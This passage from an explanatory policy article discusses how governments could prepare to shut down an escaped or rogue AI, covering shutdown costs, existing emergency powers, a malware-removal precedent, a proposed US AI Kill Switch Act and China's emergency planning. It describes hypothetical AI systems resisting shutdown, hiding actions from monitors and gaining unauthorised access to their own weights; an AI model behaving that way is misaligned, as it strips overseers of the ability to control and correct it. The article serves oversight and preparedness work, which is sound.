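Governments can also prepare for the harm their own response would cause. Gruetzemacher wants them to plan how to supply food, medicine and electricity during a shutdown, and says no country has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Better preparation would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. If preparation halved the cost of the $100 billion shutdown in the earlier example, the shutdown would be worth ordering at a 0.5 percent chance of danger instead of 1 percent.

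Governments have reason to plan ahead even if they don't believe an AI could go rogue. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. Countries that recover from them with little loss could end up ahead of countries that adopted advanced AI first.

### What exists today

Governments already have some useful powers, but they designed most of them for other emergencies.

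| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns of stock trading, grids and reactors | In use, but not designed to stop an AI |
| Removing malware from American computers under a court order | In use against ordinary malware |
| Reporting serious AI incidents in California | Required by law |
| China's emergency planning system | In force for emergencies in general |
| A federal power to shut down dangerous AI in the United States | A bill in Congress |
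| A British power to shut down data centres running dangerous AI | Proposed, but the government opposed it |
| Gruetzemacher's framework | An academic proposal |
| Tool AI for use against a rogue AI | A concept |

The closest real-world precedent for hunting down an escaped AI is the removal of malware under court warrants. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had used such warrants to delete malware called PlugX from about 4,250 American computers. PlugX wasn't an AI and couldn't respond to the removal. The warrants also covered only computers in the United States, so using the same approach against an escaped AI would require help from other countries.

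American officials have no similarly tested way to cut off an AI's electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and legally. If a company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Even then, the data centre might keep running on its own backup power, as sites did in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable machines. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

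Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would give the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and it could later go to a federal appeals court.

The bill would allow an order after an AI had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage without its developer or operator intending it. It would also allow one if the AI had interfered with a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. These additional conditions would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but only if somebody had noticed what the AI was doing. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the bill provides for containment rather than eradication. Keeping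 the weights would help investigators but leave a dangerous file in existence.

Congress hasn't passed the Kill Switch Act. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, hopes to pass the act before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that kill switch proposals still leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

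China may have a better starting point. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the country already has an emergency law and a national planning system that assign responsibilities and require preparation. The paper proposes using them for AI, with an emphasis on preventing disasters. A general system for mobilising people quickly would be valuable, but officials would still need procedures for tracing and isolating an AI.

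No public record shows that any government has rehearsed shutting down an escaped AI on real machines. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that lawmakers can easily authorise a shutdown but need a test to find out whether the procedure works. Governments could start by running a harmless program in a single data centre and measuring how long it takes to find the machines it runs on, reach their owner and switch the machines off.
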